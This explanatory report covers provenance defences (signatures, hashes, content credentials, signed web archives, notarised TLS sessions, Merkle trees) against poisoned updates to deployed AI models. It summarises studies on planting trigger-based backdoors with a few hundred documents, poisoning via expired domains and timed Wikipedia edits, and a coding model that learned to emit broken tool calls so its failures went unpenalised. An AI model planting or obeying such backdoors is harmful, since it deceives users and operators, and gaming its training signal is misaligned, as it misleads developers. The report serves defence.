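# Signed sources and chains of custody as a defence against poisoned updates to deployed AI models

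## How deployed models are updated, how updates are poisoned, and what a signature proves

A large language model produces text using billions of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts. Developers train a model at great cost and then release it. Users want it to cover last week's regulation or their own company's procedures, so people keep supplying it with documents after release. An attacker who gets a document into that supply can change what the model outputs or does. A poisoned update is a change to a deployed model's weights, memory or document collection that carries content an attacker planted.

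One defence against this is to inspect each document's text or its effect on the model. Another is to check the document's provenance, the record of where it came from and what people and programs did to it on the way. In the strictest version, a chain of custody, every party that handled or changed the document signs its own step. A system that relies on provenance can stop an attack without recognising it, by refusing documents that no acceptable party vouches for. How well this protects a model depends on how documents reach it.

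### Four routes into a deployed model

Most commercial models do not learn from the people who use them. The developer freezes the weights before release, and according to Transformer's article *Teaching AI to learn*, telling a model in a chat that it did a good job does not change its weights. New material therefore has to come in another way.

The oldest way to update a deployed model is periodic fine-tuning: training the existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, then releasing the new version. To save money, developers often leave the original weights alone and train an adapter, a small set of added weights that they can swap or remove, usually with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Fine-tuning is an ordinary commercial service in late 2026. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes a product in which customers supply the data and training code and the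 company runs the hardware. The product launched with 14 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) and has since added more than 20.

*What I learned from companies training their own models* (2026), by the technology writer Ben Lorica, describes several companies that go further. Thomson Reuters takes a strong open-weight model, continues its basic training on the company's own data and then puts it through several further stages. The company first tried simple LoRA fine-tuning, which made the models better at the targeted tasks but worse at others. At the software company C3 AI, retrieval alone gave an 11 percent pass rate on an internal coding test, because the company's own type system appears in no public training data. With agents and tools, frontier models reached around 60 percent but took roughly two minutes per response.

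OpenAI, by contrast, is phasing out self-serve fine-tuning. It closed the service on May 7, 2026 to organisations that had not used it before, and under the schedule on its *Deprecations* page, the remaining active customers lose the ability to start new jobs on January 6, 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will run until OpenAI retires the base models they are built on. Companies that move to open-weight models will have to decide for themselves which documents to admit.

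The second route is to update the weights from live use. The clearest commercial case is Cursor's coding tool, which runs on the company's own model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours. The company collects billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from users' sessions, turns the users' reactions into reward signals, adjusts all the weights, tests the new version and releases it if nothing has got significantly worse. The weights stay fixed between releases, and the data is mostly behaviour rather than documents. But anyone with an account can contribute to that data, and flaws in how it is collected affect what the model learns. One such flaw caused trouble without any attack. At first the team discarded examples in which the model had made an invalid tool call, so the model learned to emit broken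 calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures never counted against it.

Continuous learning, with no pause for testing, is still at the research stage. In Google's Titans design, a small memory module updates its own weights when it receives surprising input, while the main model stays frozen. HOPE, a model that Google's researchers built to test a related design called Nested Learning, has between 760 million and 1.3 billion weights, which is tiny by current standards. In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* said that continual learning at scale was still some way off for frontier models. Gradient Flow's newsletter article *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* also treats routine weight updates as the harder step, and lists poisoning, auditability and rollback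 among the problems that teams must solve first.

The other two routes, retrieval stores and persistent memory, do not change the weights. A retrieval store is a collection of documents that a model searches and reads when it answers. Researchers at Meta introduced the method in 2020, and it is now nearly universal. ChatGPT and Gemini use it when they search the web before answering, with the open web as the store. Persistent memory, also in wide commercial use, consists of notes that an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks over many steps) saves in one session and reads in later ones. Transformer points out that Claude's memory of a user is a separate database, which the model consults much as it would an attached file. Gradient Flow describes a related method, in which agents revise their own standing instructions, and explains that all such methods are attractive because they are comparatively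 cheap and people can inspect and reverse them.

For a defender, the update routes differ most in how easily harm can be reversed. The owner of a retrieval store can delete a harmful document. If the harm is in the weights, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's view is that someone has to make precise changes to the model's parameters, which nobody knows how to do reliably. An adapter falls in between, since its owner can remove it whole but loses everything useful it had learned. A provenance check on a retrieval store can therefore still help after a document has been added. For training data, defenders have to check it before training or keep a record good enough to show afterwards which version of the model to go back to.

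### How poisoning works and how little it takes

A poisoned document in a retrieval store or a memory affects the model when a search returns it and it enters the model's input alongside legitimate material. Poisoned training documents change the model's weights. Training makes the model more likely to produce text like the text it sees, so documents that repeatedly pair a particular phrase with a particular response strengthen that pairing. If the phrase is rare, the effect stays hidden until somebody uses it. Researchers call this a backdoor and the phrase its trigger. Ordinary testing tends to miss backdoors because testers do not know the trigger.

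For years, researchers measured the amount of poisoned data such an attack needs as a share of the training data. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), which covers attacks on pretraining, fine-tuning, training from human feedback and retrieval, still records this amount as a percentage for each study. By this measure, large models look safe. If an attacker needs to poison 0.1 percent of the data, a figure from earlier work, then an attack on a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens would take 260 million poisoned tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

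In October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities published an experiment that contradicted that reasoning. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for efficient training, so the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

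Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of an ordinary document, followed by a fixed trigger phrase and 400 to 900 random tokens. The team wanted the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. To test this, they had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations, a measure of how improbable a text is. A rise of more than 50 with the trigger meant the text was visibly damaged.

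With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed at every model size. With 250, it worked at every size, and perplexity had risen by more than 200 at the end of training. For the largest model, those 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 percent of its training data. For the smallest, they made up 0.0035 percent. The attack worked equally well despite this more than twentyfold difference, so its success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data.

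That result concerns basic training, which takes place before deployment. The paper's fine-tuning experiments are more relevant to updates. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, on a mixture of harmless examples, harmful requests followed by refusals, and harmful requests with a trigger followed by compliance. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made very little difference. How often the model complied with triggered requests again depended on the number of poisoned examples, and it still refused harmful requests without the trigger. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public interface.

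Making a model produce gibberish on command is more a nuisance than a danger, and Anthropic notes that earlier studies found it harder to plant insecure code or to get round a model's safety training. Nobody yet knows whether 250 poisoned documents would suffice for models far above 13 billion parameters. The team did not test whether backdoors planted in basic training survive the safety training that follows in practice, and in a side experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. The figure of 250 belongs to one simple attack, so it would be a mistake to design a defence around it. The more important finding is that defenders cannot rely on clean data to dilute the poison.

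This is a problem for a defender who filters content. If 250 planted documents are enough and a filter catches nine in ten, the attacker has to submit 2,500, which is easy with a text generator. Anthropic argues that attackers' main difficulty has been getting material they control into the training set at all, rather than the number of examples they could insert, since anyone sure of placing one web page could simply make the page longer. If that is right, controlling who may contribute makes the hardest part of the attack harder, but one wrongly admitted source can be enough for the attack to succeed.

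*Adaptation or Poisoning?* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, November 2026) showed in a research set-up that a user's chat messages, without any documents, can poison an adapter that learns during the session, so that the model complies more often with harmful requests.

### One altered document

The cryptography behind provenance is standard and can be shown in a page. Suppose a medicines regulator publishes a notice giving the maximum daily dose of a drug as 40 milligrams. A hospital copies the notice into its assistant model's retrieval store and saves it for the next round of fine-tuning. Along the way, someone changes the 40 to 400. The altered notice has the same letterhead and grammar, so a filter that looks for suspicious text would very probably pass it.

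A hash would expose the change. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. The widely used SHA-256 produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always produces the same fingerprint, adding a single zero to the file produces a completely different one, and no one knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same fingerprint. If the hospital has the hash of the original notice, it can compute the hash of its own copy and compare the two. But the hospital may not have the original hash, because computing a hash requires no secret, and an attacker who can replace the notice on a server can often replace the hash published next to it.

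A digital signature closes that gap. The regulator holds a pair of mathematically linked keys, one private and one public. In the common scheme, it computes the hash of the notice, H(m), and uses the private key to produce a signature, s = Sign(private key, H(m)). The hospital hashes its own copy and runs Verify(public key, H(m), s) to check whether the signature is valid. The extra zero in the file changes the hash, so verification fails. The attacker cannot sign the altered text without the private key, which cannot practically be derived from the public key.

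A message authentication code, such as HMAC, does a similar job to a signature but uses one secret key instead of a key pair. The hospital's import program could compute a tag from the key and the notice, t = HMAC(k, m), and its assistant could recompute the tag whenever it reads the notice. This is fast and simple, and it suits records that never leave one organisation, such as the notes an agent keeps for itself. But anyone who can check a tag can also make one. A valid tag would show that either the import program or the assistant produced it, but an outsider couldn't tell which. A publisher therefore needs a signature for a document that thousands of strangers must be able to check.

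All this assumes that the hospital has the regulator's real public key. An attacker could generate a new pair of keys, sign the altered notice with the private one and present the public one as the regulator's. The usual defence is a certificate, which is a statement signed by an authority the hospital already trusts that a certain public key belongs to a certain name until a certain date. If the private key is stolen, the authority can revoke the certificate before that date. The hospital still relies on the authority to have checked properly whose key it was before signing.

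The last piece is the attestation, a signed statement about how something was made, by whom and from what. The hospital needs one as soon as it processes the notice. Suppose the regulator signed a PDF and the hospital extracts the plain text. The text is a different file with a different hash, so the regulator's signature is not valid for it, even though nobody has done anything wrong. The operator of the extraction program can sign a statement that a specific version of the program produced this text from that PDF, identifying both files by their hashes. Readers can then trace the text back to the regulator, but they also rely on the operator and on every later party that adds a link to the chain.

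### Four claims that are easy to confuse

People describe a document that passes such checks as "verified", and the word covers at least four different claims.

The weakest claim is that the bytes are unchanged. A matching hash supports this, given a reliable copy of the original hash, but only for the period since somebody computed that original. If the zero was added to the dose before then, the file with the wrong dose will still match.

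The next claim is that the named party signed the document. A valid signature also covers the first claim, since it fails if the file has changed since signing. But the mathematics proves only that someone who could use the private key signed these bytes. To conclude that the regulator signed them, one has to assume that the certificate is correct and that only the regulator could use its key. A signature also doesn't show that the document is current. If the regulator lowers the dose next year, the old notice will still have a valid signature.

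Whether the signer is trustworthy is a separate question, and no computation settles it. Somebody at the hospital decides that the store may accept notices from this regulator but not posts from a supplements retailer, and records the decision in a trust list, the set of keys or publishers whose signatures the system accepts. The retailer can sign its posts just as securely as the regulator can. Trust also depends on the subject, so a hospital might sensibly accept the regulator's word on doses but not on software.

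Finally, a signature does not prove that the content is true. Content from a trustworthy publisher is more likely to be true, which is the whole reason for keeping a trust list, but it can still be false. Much unsigned, anonymous writing is also correct, and a system that admits only signed documents will lose it. The loss is greatest where a model is supposed to learn from a stream of true and false claims, most of which have no publisher behind them.

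Cryptography settles the first claim and most of the second. It gives a starting point for assessing the other two by establishing which party vouches for which text.

### Five sources of harm

Which claim fails depends on who caused the harm, and five cases cover most of the ground.

The first attacker alters files in transit or storage, adding the zero on a mirror site, in a cloud folder or on the network in between. This attacker has no authority over the document and no key. Signatures were designed for this case and work well against it, provided that the system checks them, and checks them late enough. If the hospital verifies a signature only on arrival, it will not detect a change made on its own disk a week later.

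An anonymous contributor can write a new file, such as a web page, a forum post or an edit to a public wiki, and wait for a collector to pick it up, without altering anyone else's file. The new file may have no signature, or a valid one from a key that nobody has seen before, which is little more useful than none. A system can shut this contributor out by refusing unknown sources. The 250 documents in the experiment by Souly and colleagues represent this kind of attack, because pretraining draws heavily on the public web.

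Each contribution from a registered user can be traced to an account, but that may reveal little about who made it, because many services let anyone open as many accounts as they like. This category includes the user who poisons a session adapter through chat, and would include a group of Cursor customers who agreed to reward bad code. In these cases the record of origin is accurate, and the mistake is letting any account holder teach the model. The record can still be used afterwards to find everything else the same account contributed.

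When a publisher or insider is compromised, the harmful document comes from a source on the trust list. A thief may have copied the regulator's private key, or an employee with proper access may have put the extra zero into the notice before it was signed. The hospital sees a valid signature in either case. Souly and colleagues raise a version of this risk for fine-tuning, where developers often buy data from outside contractors whom an attacker could infiltrate. They add that researchers have studied the feasibility of this attack much less than the feasibility of poisoning the web. Provenance checks can limit the damage, for instance by requiring two independent signatures or by making revocation quick, but they cannot identify the first bad document.

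The last source of harm is an honest publisher's mistake. There is no attacker, so strictly speaking this is not poisoning. The regulator's staff mistype the dose, approve the notice and sign it with an uncompromised key. The bytes are unchanged, the regulator did sign them, and it deserves its place on the trust list. The model will still show a doctor the wrong dose, 400 milligrams, until the regulator notices and issues a correction and the hospital finds every copy, extract and trained adapter made from the first notice.

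## Establishing who published a document

The hospital could check the regulator's notice because the regulator had signed it. Few web publishers sign their pages, yet much of the new material that models take in comes from the web. Anyone who collects an unsigned page needs some other evidence of who published it.

Suppose a company runs an assistant model for car buyers and fine-tunes it every Sunday on the week's motoring news. On Tuesday its crawler, a program that downloads web pages, collects a newspaper article about a car recalled for faulty brakes. An attacker wants the assistant to learn that a rival carmaker's car was recalled instead. The company wants to be sure on Tuesday that the text comes from the newspaper, and it may have to prove this to an auditor months later. Ordinary web security helps the crawler confirm the source during the download, but it leaves no evidence for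 the auditor to check.

### What an encrypted connection proves, and to whom

Most websites use Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind "https" addresses. A TLS connection starts with a handshake, in which the newspaper's server presents a certificate for its domain name and signs part of the exchange with its private key. The crawler checks the certificate and the signature. During the handshake, the server and the crawler also compute shared secret keys. The server then uses these keys to encrypt the article and add a tag, much like the HMAC in the hospital's import program, so the crawler can detect any change made on the way.

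The server signs the handshake but not the article. Only the tag protects the text, and the crawler holds the key that makes such tags. The company could put the rival's car into the article, compute a new tag and produce a recording of the session that looks as genuine as the real one. An auditor therefore has no reason to believe either recording. *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026), from TLSNotary, an open-source project that works on this problem, compares such a recording to a screenshot of a bank balance, which the owner could have edited.

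Tuesday's check may not be enough for the company's purposes, because the certificate only ties the server to a domain name, and a domain name can change owners.

### Expired domains and well-timed edits

The importance of establishing who published a document became clear when *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined how an attacker would get poisoned files into a large training set. Hundreds of earlier papers had assumed that the attacker could.

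Because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, the maintainers of many large image datasets publish only a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images from those addresses. The files there may have changed since the maintainers looked at them. Domain names are rented, and when the holder stops paying, anyone can rent the name and serve whatever they like at the old addresses. TLS does not detect this change, because the new holder can get a valid certificate. Researchers who rented expired domains got valid certificates for them.

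The attack was cheap. In LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images, 0.71 percent were on expired domains. At July 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled 0.01 percent of the dataset for $60 a year, and $1,000 would have bought at least 0.05 percent. Older lists were more vulnerable. In PubFig, a collection of celebrity faces from 2010, 6.48 percent of the images were on expired domains. New lists were vulnerable too. On the day COYO-700M was released, $1,000 would already have bought 0.1 percent of its images, because some domains had expired during the nearly one year its makers spent collecting them.

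To test whether so few images could do harm, the team replaced 1,000 images in its own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025 percent of the total, and trained an image model on the result. The model misclassified a chosen picture in 60 percent of attempts. The team also rented six expired domains from each dataset, answered every request with "not found" and logged who asked. Over six months it counted more than 800 downloads that it could have poisoned. It looked for signs that anyone had already used the attack and found none.

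A second attack requires no domain. Wikipedia forbids crawlers on its live site and instead publishes regular snapshots of all its articles, which developers use to train models. At the time, a program made the English snapshot on the 1st and 20th of each month, copying articles in order of ID number at a steady pace. The team could usually predict from the public edit history, to within about half an hour, when the program would copy an article. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but about a third of reversions took more than an hour. An attacker who edits an article shortly before the program copies it can therefore get the edit into the snapshot, where it stays even after a volunteer corrects the live page.

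The team estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5 percent of English articles this way. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 percent, with a median of 8.2 percent. The team calculated these figures from edit records alone, without changing anything on Wikipedia, and limits on how fast one person can edit would lower them in practice. But an attacker needs far less, since Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents for their backdoor.

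If a newspaper is still in business when the crawler visits its site, nobody can have taken over its domain through expiry. The risk is greater when a company works through an old list of local newspapers, some of which have closed and let their domains lapse. An attacker could register one of those domains, and the crawler would then collect the attacker's article over a valid TLS connection.

### Hash checks and pages that change

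Carlini and colleagues proposed hashes as the remedy for expired domains. Maintainers would publish each file's SHA-256 hash alongside its address, and users would discard any download that did not match. Someone who buys an expired domain can't get altered files past this check, provided that the maintainers are honest and nobody has tampered with their list.

The check also discards many harmless files. The team still had the original images from Conceptual Captions 3M, a dataset from 2018, and downloaded them again in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million had the same hash. The other 1.8 million had changed, although the team had found no sign of an attack in that dataset. Website owners compress, crop and resize their pictures or replace them with sharper versions. A perceptual hash, which stays the same when a picture changes only slightly,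 would keep more of these images. But researchers have shown that attackers can make harmful changes to a picture without changing its perceptual hash.

Hashes probably work less well for news pages than for photographs. A corrected spelling, a new headline or a different advertisement changes the file, and the user cannot tell from the hash whether an editor or an attacker made the change.

In response to the study, the maintainers of six of the datasets, including LAION-400M and Conceptual Captions 3M, began publishing SHA-256 hashes of their images. The researchers also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the download requests they had logged. Publishing hashes achieves little if nobody checks them. Two older face datasets already included hashes, but most of the popular scripts for downloading those datasets ignored them. Three large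 datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

In August 2024, LAION (2024) released Re-LAION-5B, a new version of its largest list, after Stanford researchers found links to child abuse images in the old one. According to heise online's *RE-LAION-5B*, the list holds the address and a hash of each image file. LAION used lists of link and image hashes to find and remove the illegal entries, so hashes have helped to clean a dataset as well as to check downloads.

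Hashing a Wikipedia snapshot does not protect against a harmful edit that is already in the file when someone computes the hash. Carlini and colleagues suggested copying articles in random order, or delaying each snapshot's release and applying any corrections trusted editors make before then. They estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50 to 90 percent. Researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out.

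Hash checks have a more basic shortcoming for a model that learns from the news, because they show that a file matches an earlier copy, and an article published this morning has none. The company needs evidence of where the article came from, either from the publisher or from someone who saw the page.

### Credentials that the publisher attaches

The most direct evidence would be the newspaper's own signature on the article. The leading standard for such signatures comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google and Microsoft. The standard defines a Content Credential, a signed record of a file's history that is stored in the file or alongside it. C2PA designed it mainly for photographs and video, but a newspaper can sign an article the same way.

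The newspaper first gets a certificate in its own name. Its publishing software then writes a set of assertions, which are statements about the file. Two are compulsory (C2PA, 2025). One lists what the signer did, such as "created" or "published". The other, the hard binding, contains a hash that ties the record to this exact file. The software combines the assertions into a claim and signs it with the newspaper's private key. It should also get a signed timestamp from an independent authority, because otherwise the credential becomes invalid when the certificate expires.

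To verify the article, the crawler hashes it and compares the result with the hard binding, checks the signature on the claim, and follows the certificate to an authority on C2PA's official trust list. If these checks succeed, the company can keep the file and give it to the auditor, who can repeat them without trusting the company, which TLS does not allow.

C2PA's trust list names the authorities that may issue certificates, but it doesn't identify trustworthy publishers. An attacker who qualifies for a certificate could copy the article, change the car and sign the result. Similarly, *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) describes attackers who remove a file's credential and attach a new one with different assertions. The crawler would find a valid signature in both cases, so the company also needs its own trust list of newspapers it accepts.

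The C2PA standard added support for plain text only in version 2.3, which C2PA (2026) announced in February. C2PA's earlier *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* recommends Content Credentials as a defence against data poisoning, but with the credential for a text dataset in a separate file. Version 2.4, which followed in April, allows three methods for text. Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, from a company that sells signing services, describes them. A publisher of web pages can put the credential, or a link to it, in the head of the page, which browsers read but do not display. In source code and similar files, the credential can go in a comment. For plain text, the software encodes the credential as invisible characters at the end of the text, so that it survives copying and pasting.

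The invisible characters are variation selectors, which the Unicode standard for text provides so that software can choose between different forms of the same character. In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, a discussion paper for Unicode's technical committee, Constable and Hadley (2026) point out that C2PA's method breaks the standard's rules for these selectors. They also suggest that the method is being hurried because the EU's AI Act requires AI providers to mark machine-generated text. If that requirement drives adoption, many of the first signatures on text may come from AI companies labelling their models' output rather than from newspapers vouching for their reporting.

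Each of the three methods can also easily fail when a company crawls web pages for training. Software that prepares the pages usually keeps the body of the article and discards the page's head, where the credential would be. A cleaning step that deletes invisible characters would remove the plain-text version. If the page only links to a credential, the crawler has to fetch the credential along with the page, in case the newspaper later moves it. Extracting the text also breaks the hard binding, just as it broke the signature on the regulator's PDF, so the company has to check the credential on the original file and keep that file.

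Credentials often disappear before a crawler arrives. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a survey from October 2026, notes that screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads strip them. Publishers can store a copy of the credential in a public repository and find it through a hidden watermark or a fingerprint of the content. Because fingerprints can also match files that are only similar, C2PA recommends that a person review the result, which is impractical for a crawler that collects thousands of pages a day.

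Even an intact credential may prove less than it seems to. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent security analysis of versions 2.2 to 2.4 of the standard by researchers from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, the US National Security Agency and a private firm. The researchers replaced the timestamp on a signed image, and the checking tools displayed the new date without a warning. Two approved tools disagreed about whether the same file was valid. The standard also lets a signer exclude parts of a file from the hash, and the researchers changed the location recorded in a photograph from a Google phone without breaking the signature. An image from a pilot programme run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the checks in January 2025 and failed them a year later, although nobody had changed the file.

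The team's most serious finding for model updates is that the standard makes checking for revoked certificates optional, so a tool may go on accepting signatures made with a stolen key. C2PA recommends that signers include the certificate's status in the credential, but a thief has no reason to do so. C2PA adopted some of the team's suggestions in version 2.3 and none of the rest in version 2.4. The underlying cryptography is sound, and the company could fix some of these problems by always checking for revocation and accepting only credentials that cover the whole text.

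### Archives that the collector signs

If the newspaper signs nothing, the party that downloads the article can sign a record of what it received. Webrecorder, which makes open-source tools for archiving websites, describes a method for this in *WACZ Signing and Verification*. WACZ is its format for packing a recorded visit to a website into one file. The package contains the page, the images, the server's responses, and a manifest that lists all these files with their hashes. The archivist signs the hash of the manifest, so the signature covers everything in the package.

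Webrecorder allows two kinds of signature. An anonymous signature comes with only a public key, so readers must find out whose key it is some other way. For the stronger kind, the archivist signs with a key that has a TLS certificate for the archivist's domain, and an independent timestamp server then signs that signature. To check the package, a reader recomputes the hashes, verifies both signatures and both certificates, and confirms that the archivist's stated time is within ten minutes of the timestamp.

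The newspaper does not have to cooperate or even know about the archive, but the signature shows only that a particular archivist recorded these files at about this time. It does not show that the newspaper's server sent them. Webrecorder acknowledges this limit and explains that TLS leaves no proof of what a server sent. It mentions signed exchanges, a proposal under which servers would sign their pages, but every server would have to support the new format.

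In the car example, the company could sign its own archive on Tuesday. The auditor would still have to trust that the company recorded the article honestly, but the timestamp would stop the company from changing the car's name in November and passing the result off as Tuesday's article. It would also protect the company if an employee altered the stored copy later, as long as someone checked the archive before training.

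Evidence is stronger when it comes from an archivist with no stake in the matter. The Associated Press has used an independent archive of a tweet embedded in one of its articles. Webrecorder's *An update on the WACZ format* (2023) explains that Starling Lab, a research centre at Stanford, recorded the tweet and signed the archive with its own server's certificate. If the tweet is later edited or deleted, readers can still check what Starling Lab recorded and when, but they have to trust that the recording matches the original tweet.

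The main practical risk is that the company will save space by keeping only the extracted text that the model trains on and discarding the rest of the package. The signature covers the complete recording, so the text alone can't prove who published the document.

### A witness to the connection

Cryptographers have found a way to prove to an outsider what a server sent without requiring the server to do anything extra. The method withholds part of the key from the crawler so that it cannot forge the tag. In *DECO* (Zhang, Maram and colleagues, 2019), the crawler and a witness together perform the handshake with the newspaper's server. To the server, this looks like an ordinary connection. The crawler and the witness each end up with a share of the key that makes the tags, so neither can make a tag alone. They jointly compute the tag for the crawler's request without revealing their shares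 to each other. When the article arrives, the crawler commits to it by sending the witness a value that fixes the content. The witness hands over its share only after this commitment, so the crawler can check the tag but can no longer change the article.

TLSNotary's software uses the same principle. The witness has to be online during the download and can't be added afterwards. If the auditor were online on Tuesday, they could be the witness and would not have to trust anyone. An auditor who comes months later has to rely on a notary, a third party that witnessed the download and signed an attestation of what it saw. Anyone can check the notary's signature, but the notary and the company could have invented the session together. TLSNotary suggests asking several independent notaries and accepting the article only if enough of them agree.

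The method is slow for a crawler and uses a lot of bandwidth. In DECO's tests over the internet, the joint handshake took 2.85 seconds and the joint request another 2.52. TLSNotary's documentation estimates that, with an upgrade planned for 2025, the crawler would have to upload about 39 megabytes to the witness for a 1-kilobyte request and a 100-kilobyte response. A million articles of that size would require 39 terabytes of uploads. The software also supports only TLS 1.2, an older version that most servers still accept. PSE, the group behind the software, lists the work on TLS 1.3 as paused and version 1.0 as still to come on its project page, *TLSNotary*.

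TLSNotary's *Proxy Mode* describes a lighter variant in which the witness relays and records the encrypted traffic between crawler and server. Afterwards, the crawler proves that its keys fit the recorded traffic. This uses much less data, but an attacker who can redirect the witness's connection to a fake server can deceive the witness.

Much of this cryptography is unnecessary for a public news article. It lets the crawler hide parts of the page from the witness, such as a password or an account number, and the brake article contains nothing secret. An independent archivist could visit the page and sign a WACZ package instead. This would cost much less, though the auditor would have to trust the archivist instead of the notary. Notarised sessions make more sense for articles behind a paywall or for data that only the company's own account can reach.

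A notary can confirm only which domain sent an article. If an attacker rents a defunct newspaper's domain and publishes an article there, the notary will correctly attest that the article came from that domain. An archivist has the same limitation. A Content Credential offers better protection against this attack, because renting the domain does not give the attacker the newspaper's signing key.

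### How much of the web carries a publisher's signature

No one seems to have published a count of the web pages that carry a valid signature from their publisher. C2PA reports that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had live applications of Content Credentials as of February 2026. That figure counts organisations, not pages, and can include organisations that sign photographs but no articles.

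The other evidence suggests that very little text carries a credential. Publishers have to opt in, and the standard did not cover plain text until version 2.3. Before that, they would have had to keep each credential in a separate file that few crawlers would have looked for. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a credential as evidence when it is present and "silent when absent". The company therefore has no reason to suspect the brake article just because it is unsigned.

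A crawler that accepted only signed pages would miss nearly all honest news, so this rule would be a poor way to collect text for basic training. It could work for a weekly update from a few dozen newspapers, because the company updating the model could ask them to sign their articles, perhaps as part of a licensing contract. For other articles, the company can record which domain served the page and when, check that the domain has not recently changed hands, and have an independent archivist sign a copy of the most important pages.

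## Signing a collection and checking it before it is loaded

By Sunday, the company that runs the car-buying assistant has about 4,000 articles, some with evidence of their origin, and combines them into one training set. Between Tuesday's download and Sunday's training, an intruder or an employee could edit one article, add another, or delete the articles that contradict it. Checking each article's signature would expose an edit but not a deletion, because a deleted article leaves no signature to check.

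### One signature for thousands of files

A signed manifest, like the one in a WACZ package, lists every chosen article with its hash. Before training, a program verifies the signature, hashes every file again and compares the results with the list. An edited article no longer matches its entry, and a deleted article leaves an entry without a file. The program also has to reject any file that is not on the list, or an attacker could get a new article into the training data by adding it to the folder.

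*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that companies can use instead of inventing their own. Engineers from Google, NVIDIA and other companies developed it for the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. One manifest can cover a model's weights, settings and datasets, and the signature sits in a separate file, so nobody has to repackage the data. A company can sign with a certificate, a bare key, or Sigstore, a service that ties signatures to login identities. When the specification came out in June 2025, its developers had yet to add fields for details such as the sources of the training data.

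### Checking one file with a hash tree

A plain manifest works well for 4,000 articles, since their SHA-256 hashes take up only 128 kilobytes. For a list of 400 million images, such as LAION-400M, the hashes alone would take up almost 13 gigabytes. Anyone checking a single image would need every hash, because the signature covers the whole list.

A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, avoids this by hashing the hashes in pairs until only one is left. For four articles, the calculation is:

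- h1, h2, h3 and h4 are the hashes of the four articles
- left = H(h1, h2) and right = H(h3, h4)
- root = H(left, right)

The company signs only the root. If an auditor asks about the third article, the company sends the article together with h4 and "left". The auditor hashes the article to get h3, combines it with h4 to get "right", combines that with "left", and checks that the result equals the signed root. An altered article would produce a different root. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) explains that a proof for a collection of n documents needs about log₂ n of these neighbouring hashes. The company's 4,000 articles would need 12 hashes and 400 million images would need 29, which in either case take up less than a kilobyte. The auditor does not see the other documents, which is useful if the company has licensed them under confidential terms.

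A tree can also show where a collection has changed. Ali and Cassioli (2026), in *Structure-Aware Merkle Trees for Tamper-Localizable Dataset and Model Integrity*, point out that a single hash of a whole file shows only whether the file has changed. Their prototype gives every cell of a table its own place in the tree, together with its column name and row number. If the root is wrong, the program compares the tree with one built from an authentic copy and identifies the cell that changed. Locating the change matters most when a model has already trained on the altered data. A little retraining may be enough if two labels were flipped, but thousands would require a full investigation.

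In tests, the program found every change, as its design guarantees. Building the tree for a table of 50 rows and 30 columns took 195 milliseconds, about 30 times as long as building one with a hash per row. The test files were small and artificial. A collection of news articles would rarely need anything finer than one hash per article.

Ali and Cassioli record the root on a public blockchain, so nobody can quietly replace it later. But anyone can register a root there, and the record shows only which account did so and when. The person checking the root still has to find out elsewhere whose account it is.

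### Checking at the moment of use

*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) proposes a training process for sound recordings in which the training program checks the root before loading any data and stops if the root is wrong. Each entry in the tree covers a recording's label as well as its audio, so an attacker can't change either one unnoticed.

In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) argue for repeating the check every time a program uses the data, because insiders can reach files that have already passed. They cite the case of an intern who sabotaged models at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. Hashing large files repeatedly is slow on an ordinary processor, so their system hashes each batch of examples as it arrives on the graphics processor (GPU) that trains the model.

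Training programs usually shuffle their examples, and a Merkle root depends on the order of the files. Gan and Ghodsi therefore use a lattice hash, L, which adds up the hashes of individual examples and gives the same total in any order. If collections A and B have no examples in common, L(A and B together) = L(A) + L(B). The owner of a collection can add a document's hash to the total when the document arrives and subtract it when the document is removed. The system keeps a separate total for each supplier and compares it with that supplier's signed value.

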